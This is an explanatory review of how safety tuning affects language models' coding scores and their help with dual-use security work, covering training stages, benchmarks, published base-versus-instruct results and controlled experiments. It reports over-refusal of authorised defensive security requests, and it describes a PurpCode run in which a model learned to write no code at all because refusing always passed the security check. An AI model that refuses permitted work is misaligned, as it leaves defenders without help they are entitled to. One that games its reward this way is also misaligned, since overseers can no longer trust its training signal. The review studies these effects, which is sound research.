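# How Safety Tuning Affects Code Generation and Security Work in Language Models

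## Safety tuning, coding tests and dual-use security work

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, or to help with them only within limits. Developers do it because a model that can fix a programmer's bug can also help somebody write malicious software. Programmers and security specialists complain that safety tuning makes the model write worse code, and that it makes the model refuse to help people whose job is to defend computers, because their questions sound like an attacker's. Either complaint could be true without the other, and most evidence for one does not support the other.

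### How a model gets its skills and its refusals

Most developers disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can therefore follow the training of one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, from start to finish.

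Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it, across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. This doesn't reward helpfulness or even correctness. If a file contains a buggy function, the buggy function is the correct prediction. Two shorter rounds follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen areas such as code and mathematics, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text and may well follow a question with more questions.

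Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer prompts. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as the same next-token training applied to pairs of prompts and responses. The model learns to imitate the sample responses. At this stage, Olmo 3 Think was trained on a single dataset of about 2.27 million examples, including about 669,000 for coding and 90,000 for safety.

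In Olmo 3, safety tuning is part of a stage that teaches many other things, and it makes up about 4 percent of that stage's data. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually start from a written policy, then use human and synthetic examples derived from it to train the model to refuse or flag malicious requests. Where the policy is vague about security work, the examples will probably be vague too. The balance of the examples also matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, mixed in ordinary instructions because its safety data alone would have paired short task requests almost entirely with refusals. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse anything short.

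The next stage is preference training, which uses two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, which the Olmo team used, skips the second model and trains directly on the pairs. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller, weaker one. Training therefore rewarded resembling the large model rather than the small one, on both the coding prompts and the roughly 12,000 safety prompts.

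Other developers use this stage to teach refusal directly. For the safety pairs in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the preferred answer is a refusal. The developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the model produced under a special instruction, and chose the model's. In the human-written version, the rejected answer was the model's own ordinary reply. This kind of training teaches the model to avoid an answer it would have given.

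The last stage is reinforcement learning with checked rewards. The model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each attempt. For code, Ettinger and colleagues ran test cases on the result. They tried two rewards, the share of tests passed and an all-or-nothing version that paid 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets credit relative to its group:

*credit = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts at the problem*

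If two of four attempts succeed under the all-or-nothing rule, the average is 0.5, so each success gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5, and training shifts probability from the failures to the successes. If all four succeed, every credit is zero and the group gives no training signal, so the team filtered out such groups. Another language model, rather than a strict check, graded the general chat answers at this stage. But about 23,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts were coding problems, and the team lists no safety category. A refusal to write a function would pass no tests and receive no reward, while a working function with a security hole would receive the full reward unless a test exposed the hole.

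Developers can choose the order of these stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe in which checked rewards for coding come early and preference training comes last. The paper warns that later training can still erode what the model learned earlier, since each stage adjusts one shared set of parameters. The worry about coding skill is reasonable because skill and refusal depend on the same parameters, so training aimed at either can disturb the other.

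### How a coding test works

Most coding tests are modeled on HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. Software then runs the finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a bad program from doing damage, and compares its outputs with the right ones. Each problem has an average of 7.7 such tests, and the program has to pass all of them.

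Running a program is a better check than comparing it with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job, and a program that looks almost identical to the solution may be wrong. But running it reveals only the errors that the tests trigger. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2 and both are odd. Suppose a model writes a function that adds up every number in the even positions, whether or not it is odd. The function still returns the correct answers for this list and for a list of five 3s, which are 12 and 9. The error shows up only on a list such as 30, 13, 24, 321, where the correct answer is 0 and the faulty function returns 54. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+,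 a version with more rigorous tests, to address this weakness, and many developers now report results on that version.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes all the tests. Models pick their words partly at random, so one attempt is a noisy measure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 programs for each problem. If *n* is the number of programs drawn and *c* the number that pass, then

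*pass@1 = the average of c/n over all problems.*

If 50 of the 200 programs for a problem pass, that problem contributes 0.25 to the score. The version for more attempts, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k programs passes. HumanEval has become too easy to separate the best models. Success rates have climbed from single digits to over 95 percent, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Developers now also report results on harder collections, such as LiveCodeBench, which work on the same principle.

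Pass@1 on HumanEval is poorly suited to testing complaints about safety tuning. HumanEval's problems involve lists, strings and simple arithmetic, which hardly any reasonable policy would refuse, so a model could score perfectly and still refuse every question about software vulnerabilities. If a model did refuse a HumanEval problem, the refusal would count the same as a bug, and the final percentage would not distinguish between them.

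### Why defenders ask attackers' questions

Four kinds of security work recur in this debate. Exploit analysis means studying an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw) to learn how it works, which systems it threatens and whether a fix stops it. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on one's own or a client's systems. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, testers often use "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". Malware reverse engineering means taking a malicious program apart, usually without its source code, to learn what it does and how to detect it. Incident response is how an organisation deals with a break-in, and guidance from NIST (2025) covers detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents.

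All four are dual-use, meaning an answer that helps a defender could also help an attacker. Linder and colleagues give a harmless example, the request "Scan this private Python codebase for potential OWASP Top 10 security vulnerabilities". The OWASP Top 10 is a well-known public list of common risks in web applications. The same request, with the same correct answer, could be a routine check before release by the code's owner or the first step of a break-in by someone who has stolen the code.

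The same paper shows how such a request can become more harmful in steps. A scan for syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack, and the vulnerability scan contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit for whatever the scan finds, the model does a significant part of the technical work. If the user then asks it to find exposed systems and run the exploit against them, the model carries out most of the operation. There is no obvious point where defensive work ends, since penetration testers also write exploits as part of their job.

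Linder and colleagues reject stated intent as a basis for refusal, because attackers can lie about it. They propose judging the technical content of a request by how much of an attack it would perform, how much harm could follow, how useful it is to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives more weight to context. For high-risk activities such as penetration testing, it holds that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. These positions are compatible. If context is decisive but the text of a request cannot prove it, the proof has to come from somewhere else, which explains the interest in verified access, where a company checks users' identity and purpose before loosening its safeguards.

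The four kinds of work also differ in sensitivity. In planning the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic classed penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk uses that it expected to block for the time being, and malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign uses. But a defender who reverse-engineers malware still has to talk about malware, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is named for the tendency to refuse authorised defensive work because it is worded like an attack.

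### Four things that "worse" can mean

Suppose a hospital's security engineer pastes in a function that builds a database query from a web form, and asks whether an attacker could abuse it and how to confirm this on a test server. The model doesn't give a useful answer. Quite different failures could lead people to say that safety tuning has made the model worse.

The model may have lost skill, in which case it tries to answer but overlooks the flaw or suggests a check that does not work. Proof of the engineer's identity would not help, because the model is not withholding anything. If safety tuning caused the loss, a coding test that requires the same skill could in principle detect it.

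A model may also fail to answer because safety training has taught it to refuse certain kinds of requests. It may still have the skill, and may answer well if the same question is worded more blandly. To find these refusals, researchers have to ask security questions, because ordinary programming exercises will not trigger them.

A vague answer is harder to detect than an outright refusal. For example, a model might explain database injection in general terms and recommend checking all user input, without addressing the function the engineer asked about. Some developers deliberately train models to give this kind of answer, which they call a safe completion. A researcher who counts phrases like "I can't help with that" will find none and will record that the engineer received help.

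A failure may also come from outside the model. Many services run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and can block them even when the main model would have answered well. Anthropic says its classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they also block many benign requests and let through only those that look very clearly safe. The company can widen or narrow this margin. In the guide to its *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for verified access, it warns approved users that they may still run into "some model refusals and classifier blocks" during permitted work, listing the two separately. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it alone will encounter only the refusals.

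The result is the same for the engineer whether the model has lost a skill or a classifier is blocking its output, but the fixes have little in common. More coding data might restore a lost skill but would not affect a classifier, and loosening the classifier cannot bring the skill back.

### The alignment tax, and why it is hard to measure

Such losses are generally called the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they discuss the concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, the money and effort that alignment takes, and the delay it causes. Only the first, the performance tax, matters here. If the unaligned model reaches performance *Z* on some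 capability and the aligned one reaches a lower *Z′*, the difference is the tax on that capability. The tax can also be measured in extra computing power. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to reach *Z*, the tax is 100 percent.

The tax can be negative. Base models are hard to use because they are not trained to be helpful, so for most purposes a tuned model is more useful even if it is slightly worse at some tasks. The post also acknowledges that refusals of legitimate requests, known as over-refusal, may be a further performance tax. For its tests, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats over-refusal as the unnecessary refusal of a prompt that may look sensitive but is benign. The share of such prompts that a model refuses is its false refusal rate. What counts as unnecessary depends on the policy, however. If a company deliberately blocks penetration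 testing, refusing a penetration tester's request is not an error under that policy, but it hinders the tester as much as a mistaken refusal would.

Comparing the coding scores of a base model and its released version doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the model also goes through other training in between. In Olmo 3 Think, the first stage after the base model contained more than seven coding examples for every safety example, and later stages added more of both or only more coding. If the coding score rises, the coding data may have offset a loss from the safety data, while a drop could come from the chat examples or the preference pairs. Testing after each stage only partly solves this, because the safety examples are mixed with other data within a stage.

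Base and tuned models also take coding tests under different conditions. A base model is given the start of a function and continues it, while a tuned model is given a request in a chat format and tends to surround its code with explanation. The researcher then has to extract the program before running it, and mistakes in extraction can look like a loss of skill. Askell and colleagues found a similar problem in a word-prediction test, where formatting details changed the score much more than their alignment method did. Their method was only a prompt with sample conversations, but the problem remains with heavier training.

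A fairer comparison is to train the same starting model twice, with and without the safety examples, changing nothing else. Ettinger and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when choosing their data. They trained on a basic mix of 100,000 examples, and then on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category, with safety as one of the categories. But extra safety examples also make code a smaller share of the training data, so a lower coding score might come from that dilution rather than from anything about refusals. Adding a similar amount of unrelated data instead, such as everyday chat, would show whether the coding score falls by as much.

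## Published scores of base and instruction-tuned code models

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, release each code model as both a base model and an instruction-tuned variant. Any safety tuning happens when the developers turn the base model into the variant. If that tuning greatly reduces coding skill, the variant should score lower than its base model. The developers' technical reports often include both scores.

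*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest pairs in the table below, for Meta's Code Llama. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports pairs for a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does so for a family from Alibaba. The newest entry comes from *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

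Besides HumanEval, most of these developers use MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems written by crowd workers. BigCodeBench is harder and requires programs to use software libraries. CrossCodeEval tests whether a model can complete code that depends on other files in the same project. Its score is the percentage of completions identical to the original code. The other scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

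| Model | Size | Benchmark | Prompt format | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 7B | HumanEval | function header and description | 33.5 | 34.8 |
| Code Llama | 13B | HumanEval | function header and description | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| Code Llama | 34B | HumanEval | function header and description | 48.8 | 41.5 |
| Code Llama | 7B | MBPP | three solved examples first | 41.4 | 44.4 |
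| Code Llama | 13B | MBPP | three solved examples first | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Code Llama | 34B | MBPP | three solved examples first | 55.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B | HumanEval | function header and description | 34.8 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7B | HumanEval | function header and description | 49.4 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33B | HumanEval | function header and description | 56.1 | 79.3 |
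| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B | MBPP | a few solved examples first | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7B | MBPP | a few solved examples first | 60.6 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33B | MBPP | a few solved examples first | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5B | HumanEval | function header and description | 28.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | HumanEval | function header and description | 61.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | HumanEval | function header and description | 65.9 | 92.7 |
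| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5B | MBPP | description and three tests | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | MBPP | description and three tests | 76.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | MBPP | description and three tests | 83.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5B | BigCodeBench | base: code to continue; instruct: a request | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | BigCodeBench | base: code to continue; instruct: a request | 45.8 | 41.0 |
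| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | BigCodeBench | base: code to continue; instruct: a request | 53.6 | 49.6 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 40B | HumanEval | function header and description | not reported | 96.3 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 40B | CrossCodeEval | code with a missing piece | 57.8 | not reported |

### Where the instruct variants gain and lose

On HumanEval and MBPP, the instruct variant scores higher in 16 of the 18 pairs. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder more than doubles its HumanEval score, and every DeepSeek-Coder model gains more than 20 points. The gains extend beyond Python. On versions of HumanEval in eight programming languages, the average score rises from 50.3 to 69.2 for the largest DeepSeek-Coder and from 63.9 to 79.4 for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder.

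The main exception is Code Llama 34B, whose HumanEval score drops from 48.8 to 41.5 after instruction tuning, a loss of 12 problems out of 164. Rozière and colleagues, who developed the model, give this result as an example of how following instructions and "being overly safe" can lower a model's score. But their other results don't look like a loss of skill. The tuned model gained two points on MBPP. Its first answer on HumanEval worked less often, but with ten attempts at each problem it solved 77.2 percent, against 76.8 percent for the base model, so it could still write the programs.

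The drop also depends on who ran the test. Hui and colleagues tested the same released model and got 48.2, almost exactly the base model's score. It isn't clear which figure is more reliable, but the disagreement makes the drop weak evidence that safety tuning lowers scores.

The losses are clearer on a task that HumanEval doesn't cover. Rozière and colleagues hid a small function in a long Python file and asked the model what number it returned. When the function was at the start of a 16,000-token file, the 7B base model answered correctly 54.7 percent of the time and its instruct variant 7.0 percent. From base to instruct, the 34B model fell from 95.3 percent to 68.8, while the 13B model stayed at 100. Each figure comes from only 64 trials, and the differences were small when the function was further into the file. The likely cause is the length of the training examples. Hui and colleagues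 note that most instruction data is short, and they mixed in some gap-filling exercises to preserve their model's ability to handle long inputs. If that's right, this loss from instruction tuning has nothing to do with refusals.

The reports don't establish whether instruct variants are worse than base models at filling gaps in existing code, as an editor's autocomplete does. They might be, because their training concentrates on answering requests, but Guo and colleagues and Hui and colleagues tested gap-filling only on base models. Guo and colleagues recommend a base model for completion tools.

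The published results for IQuest-Coder-V1 have a similar gap. Its developers released the base model, the instruct variant and the intermediate versions, but they ran only completion tests on the base model and used all the other tests on the tuned models. Anyone with enough computing power could download the base and instruct models and score both on the same tests.

Other recent developers mostly report agent tests, in which the model works on a software project over many steps. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the developer's own score of 70.6 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Next on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports 64.6 on a similar test, DeepSWE, which the model takes inside a program that lets it act as an agent. These tests don't suit base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions. The best-documented pairs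 of base and instruction-tuned models are therefore from 2023 and 2024, and all are far weaker than current models.

### What else changes between base and instruct

The most obvious confound is the coding data used in tuning. Hui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder's instruct variants on tens of millions of lower-quality examples, then on millions of better ones. They removed most examples without code because too many of them hurt coding performance. They then did preference training, partly on pairs of programs they had run against tests. A model with this much extra training on code should score higher, whatever else it learned from tuning.

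Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, instruction-tuned a code model without any data from human annotators or stronger models. They started with 250,000 well-documented Python functions. For each function, the base model listed the programming ideas involved and invented a new exercise that used them. It then wrote several solutions to each exercise, along with tests, and the team ran the tests and kept one passing solution per exercise. Training CodeQwen1.5-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, on 74,000 of these examples raised its HumanEval+ score from 45.7 to 67.1. Every example was a coding exercise with a tested solution, so the gain shows what instruction tuning can do without refusal training.

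The choice of coding data also matters a lot. When Wei and colleagues trained the same base model on OctoPack, a dataset built mainly from programmers' descriptions of their own code changes, it scored only 50.6, which is 16.5 points lower. A difference this large would hide a drop of two or three points from safety tuning.

In Code Llama, added coding data may have hidden a small loss from instruction tuning. The instruction data came largely from Meta's general chatbot, Llama 2, and included few programming tasks. The 13B base model scored 47.0 on MBPP. It scored 46.2 after tuning on that data without extra coding exercises, and 49.4 with about 14,000 exercises added. The published base and instruction-tuned scores therefore show a gain, and only the separate experiment without the exercises shows that the rest of the tuning didn't help. The 0.8-point loss may just be noise, though, since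 the 7B model gained two points even without the exercises.

Differences in prompt format also make base and instruct scores hard to compare. On BigCodeBench, Hui and colleagues asked the base models to continue a function from its header and documentation, but gave the instruct variants a request. The instruct variants scored lower at all six sizes, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. Because the prompts differed, this drop is weak evidence of how tuning affected the models.

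Prompt format can also inflate gains. DeepSeek-Coder's instruct variants gained 23 to 30 points on HumanEval but only 3 to 5 on MBPP, even though both tests involve writing short Python functions. The MBPP prompt began with a few solved problems, which show a base model what kind of answer to produce, while the HumanEval prompt had none. Part of the HumanEval gain probably comes just from learning what kind of answer is expected.

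Rozière and colleagues saw something similar within a single model. The 13B variant without the extra coding exercises scored 46.2 on MBPP with three solved examples in the prompt, but 20.4 without them, partly because it sometimes didn't answer in the requested format. On the easiest problems in APPS, a collection of interview and competition questions, removing the examples even reversed the ranking of the finished models. With five attempts per problem, the 34B instruct model beat the 7B one by 31.6 to 12.9 when the prompt included two solved examples, but the 7B model won by 24.9 to 19.8 without them.

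This makes it risky to combine scores from different reports. Hui and colleagues give Qwen2.5-Coder 14B a HumanEval score of 64.0 as a base model and 89.6 as an instruct model. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* gives the same instruct model 62.8. Someone who compared that figure with the base score would conclude that tuning had slightly hurt the model, but its developers found a gain of 25.6 points. The 62.8 is probably a formatting or extraction error, because in the same table the smaller 7B model scores 87.2 on HumanEval and the 14B model scores 88.6 on MBPP.

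HumanEval and MBPP have been public for years, so their problems and solutions may have leaked into training data. Guo and colleagues and Hui and colleagues both removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test problem, but this filter would miss reworded copies. Leakage into pretraining data could raise the base and instruct scores alike. Leakage distorts the comparison between them if the instruction data contains test problems that were not in the base model's training data, or if tuning makes the model better at recalling leaked problems. The instruction data may well contain such problems, because other language models write much of it and may reproduce exercises from their own training data.

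LiveCodeBench reduces the risk of leakage by using recent competition questions with known dates. Wei and colleagues found that Alibaba's chat version of CodeQwen1.5-7B beats the base model by 32 points on HumanEval+ but by only 3 to 4 on LiveCodeBench. Their own model gained 21.4 points on HumanEval+ and about 2 or 3 on LiveCodeBench. Leakage is unlikely to explain their model's gap, since they had removed test problems from their starting material. LiveCodeBench is also much harder, and learning to answer in the right form doesn't help much with a problem the model can't solve. Either way, the HumanEval+ gain greatly overstates how much better the model became at programming.

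The last confound, and the most awkward for this question, is that developers seldom report how much safety data they used. Rozière and colleagues confirm that Code Llama's instruction data included safety examples, but don't give their share. Guo and colleagues mention two billion tokens of "helpful and impartial human instructions". Hui and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Coder's coding data at length but don't mention safety data. Yet in the IQuest team's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct refused 68 percent of the harmful prompts in one collection and 47.5 percent in another. Either Alibaba used safety data that it didn't describe, or the model picked up refusals indirectly, perhaps from examples that other tuned models had written. When the amount of safety training is unknown, even a clean drop in the coding score would be hard to attribute to it.

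### How a small cost could hide in one pair

Take Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, whose HumanEval score rises from 61.6 to 88.4. In whole problems, the base model solved 101 of the 164 and the instruct variant 145. Roughly speaking,

*observed change = effect of coding data + effect of format + effect of leakage − safety cost.*

The instruction-tuned model solved 44 more problems than the base model. Suppose that the same training without any safety examples would have produced a model that solved 148. Safety tuning would then have reduced the total by three problems, or 1.8 points, and everything else together would have added 47. The published scores would be the same, 61.6 and 88.4, if safety tuning had no effect and everything else added 44.

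To separate these cases, we would need to know how the model would have scored without the safety examples. Scores from other models can't replace that measurement. CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 67.1 on HumanEval+ after tuning on Wei and colleagues' data, which has no examples meant to teach refusals, and 77.7 after tuning on Alibaba's undisclosed data. Any safety data Alibaba used is unlikely to explain a gain of more than ten points, so the first score is a poor estimate of how Alibaba's model would have scored without safety tuning.

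The instruct model in the Qwen2.5-Coder pair failed 19 of the 164 problems, so it can't have refused more than 19. Even if a version without safety training had solved them all, safety tuning would have lowered the score by at most 11.6 points. For the 32B model, which scored 92.7, the limit is 7.3 points. Whatever safety tuning these models received, it didn't severely damage their ability to write short functions. For Code Llama 34B, the same calculation gives a limit of 58.5 points, which is too high to rule out much.

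The ceiling applies only to problems like those in the test, which include no security work. Safety tuning may also hurt performance mainly on hard problems, where both versions of the model already score too low to fall much.

The IQuest team's results suggest that a model that refuses more doesn't always write worse code. Their 40B model comes in an instruct version and a "thinking" version, which learned to reason at length before answering. The thinking version averages 85.0 across seven safety tests, most of which count refusals of harmful prompts, while the instruct version averages 67.8. The thinking version also scores higher on LiveCodeBench, at 77.7 to 46.9. It scores slightly lower on HumanEval, at 93.9 to 96.3, and much lower on FullStackBench, a broader programming test, at 54.8 to 71.4. Reasoning training probably explains most of the LiveCodeBench gain, so these scores can't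 show that refusing more does no harm to coding.

To measure how gap-filling training affects ordinary code generation, Rozière and colleagues trained 7B and 13B models with and without it. Scores fell by an average of 0.6 points for the 7B model and 1.1 for the 13B model when it was included. They also write that longer tuning on their instruction data, which prioritises safety, tends to make coding worse, but they report no such controlled comparison for safety data.

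## Experiments that add harmlessness training to coding models

Rozière and colleagues suspected that prioritising safety made Code Llama write worse code, but published scores aren't enough to determine whether it did. Researchers need to change the alignment step themselves and test coding before and after. Several teams have done this since 2021, but most changed other things along with the safety data, and those changes often affect the result more than the refusals do.

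### Early experiments at Anthropic

Askell and colleagues tried a mild intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words consisting of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They placed it before the problems in HumanEval and QuixBugs, two sets of Python tasks, and tested models of various sizes that they had trained further on Python code. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better with it.

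The drop in performance found in large models was outside coding. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, at every model size, and so did distillation, in which a model learns to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it. These results are not strong evidence about refusals, because none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant declining a harmful request. The prompted models also received each problem as a chat message, so the format changed too.

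A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested actual training. Crowd workers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each step. Some asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one so that training could discourage it. The team used these choices to train models that had already been trained on Python, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The feedback contained hardly any code, so any change in coding ability would be a side effect.

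On HumanEval, the training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of larger ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's samples less varied, so the team tried ten sampling settings on the 52-billion-parameter models and kept the best for each. The trained model scored higher than the original code model with either one attempt per problem or 100. The gain was modest, and giving the original model a prompt with a couple of coding examples worked slightly better. The training probably made the model better at doing what the request asked, rather than better at programming.

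The reward combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and the coding comparison doesn't include a model trained on only one of them. The two goals conflict. When Bai and colleagues used only one kind of data to train the model that predicts people's choices, it did much worse than chance at judging the other kind. A gain from the helpfulness data could therefore hide a small coding loss from the harmlessness data. The experiment does show that a large code model can be trained on both together without a net loss on short Python problems.

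### PurpCode: safety rules plus coding practice

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, designed safety training for coding models. They wanted a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks and writes code without security holes. They trained two of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each in two stages.

The first stage, rule learning, is supervised fine-tuning on examples the model produces itself:

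1. The team gives the model a request along with a long list of safety rules. If the request is likely to lead to a particular kind of flaw, they add an explanation of that flaw with good and bad code.
2. The model writes eight responses, each with an analysis of the user's intent and the risks, followed by an answer.
3. Automatic checks grade the responses. Amazon's CodeGuru, a program that analyses code without running it, looks for security flaws. Another language model looks for help with attacks and for needless refusals. Ordinary coding answers have to pass tests.
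4. The team keeps one response that passes, if there is one, and trains the model on it with only a short reminder in place of the full rules. The model therefore has to learn to recall the rules itself.

The first stage used about 32,000 prompts: 12,000 on secure code, 8,000 malicious requests, 8,000 on ordinary coding and 4,000 basic security questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts of the same four kinds, with rewards based on the same sorts of checks.

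At first, a response received a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model then learned to write no code, since that always counts as secure. So Liu and colleagues changed the reward on secure-code tasks to 1 for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, with no other response receiving 1. They kept the reward for refusals high because some of these requests are malicious and because they considered refusing better than writing vulnerable code.

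This still leaves an incentive to refuse. Suppose the model's code for some request would pass the security check with probability *p*. Then

*average reward for writing code = p, and reward for refusing = 0.8.*

Refusing earns a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.8, and the starting models wrote secure code only about 65 percent of the time in one of the team's tests. The other tasks discourage refusal, because the models earned nothing for refusing any of the 46,000 ordinary coding problems or 11,000 security questions among the 143,000 prompts.

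The table gives the results as percentages. MBPP+ is MBPP with more rigorous tests, like HumanEval+.

| Test | 14B: start | 14B: after rules | 14B: final | 32B: start | 32B: after rules | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, problems solved | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+, problems solved | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Basic security questions answered | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
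| Benign requests that sound malicious (CyberSecEval), answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| Benign coding requests (XSCode), answered with secure code | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Code that both works and is secure (CWEval) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |

Coding ability barely changed. After safety training, the 14B model solved four more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems than before, and eight fewer of the 378 MBPP+ problems. Differences this small may have nothing to do with safety. When the team repeated the second stage with a different method of choosing which prompts to learn from, the model scored 78.7 on HumanEval+ instead of 82.4, a larger difference than the one between the start and end of safety training.

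After rule learning, the 32B model answered only 62.5 percent of the benign requests that sound malicious, down from 84.4 percent. In a set of 750 prompts, the number without a proper answer rose from about 117 to about 281, then fell to about 55 after reinforcement learning. Almost none of this was visible in the model's coding scores, which fell by just four problems on HumanEval+ in the first stage and recovered in the second. The 14B model didn't have the same dip. Each size was trained only once, so it isn't clear whether model size or chance explains the difference.

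The final models refuse less than the ones Liu and colleagues started with, which suggests that safety training doesn't have to make a coding model overcautious. But the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. All the models received a system prompt with general safety rules during testing, which may have made the starting models more cautious than usual. The team also used the same judging instructions to reward the model in training and to score its refusals afterwards. On XSCode, their own set of 589 benign coding requests, they counted both insecure code and refusals as failures, so part of the gain there comes from safer code.

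The secure-code gains also depend on the test. The 14B model's score rose from 39.6 to 98.4 on CodeLMSec, which checks just for flaws, but only from 48 to 52 on CWEval, which also requires the code to work.

PurpCode can't isolate the effect of harmlessness data because it trains the model to refuse attacks, avoid security flaws, reason in a set format, solve more coding problems and answer security questions all at once. The coding practice may have offset a loss of coding ability from the other training, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without that practice.

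### Training on refusals alone

Studies of the "safety tax" come closer to isolating the effect of training on refusals. They use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to reason this way often weakens a model's earlier safety training, so developers add more afterwards. *Safety Tax* (2025), which named the effect, found that this extra training lowered reasoning scores on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on safe answers with long reasoning, but it also lowered reasoning scores more.

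Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, added coding tests to a similar experiment. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful requests paired with refusals. This experiment isolates the effect of harmlessness data better than the others with coding scores, because the training included no coding practice that could hide a loss and no helpfulness data that could produce a gain. Ordinary training, which can adjust every parameter, made the models much safer but lowered their scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

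The loss largely disappeared when they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts how far training can reshape the model. A layer's parameters form a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin grids:

*W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,*

where *r*, the rank, is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and *α* sets the size of the change. At rank 1, training controls a change to a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 with only 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Even at rank 1, the models became about as safe as with ordinary training. The 14B model still lost a little on both coding tests, while the 7B model improved.

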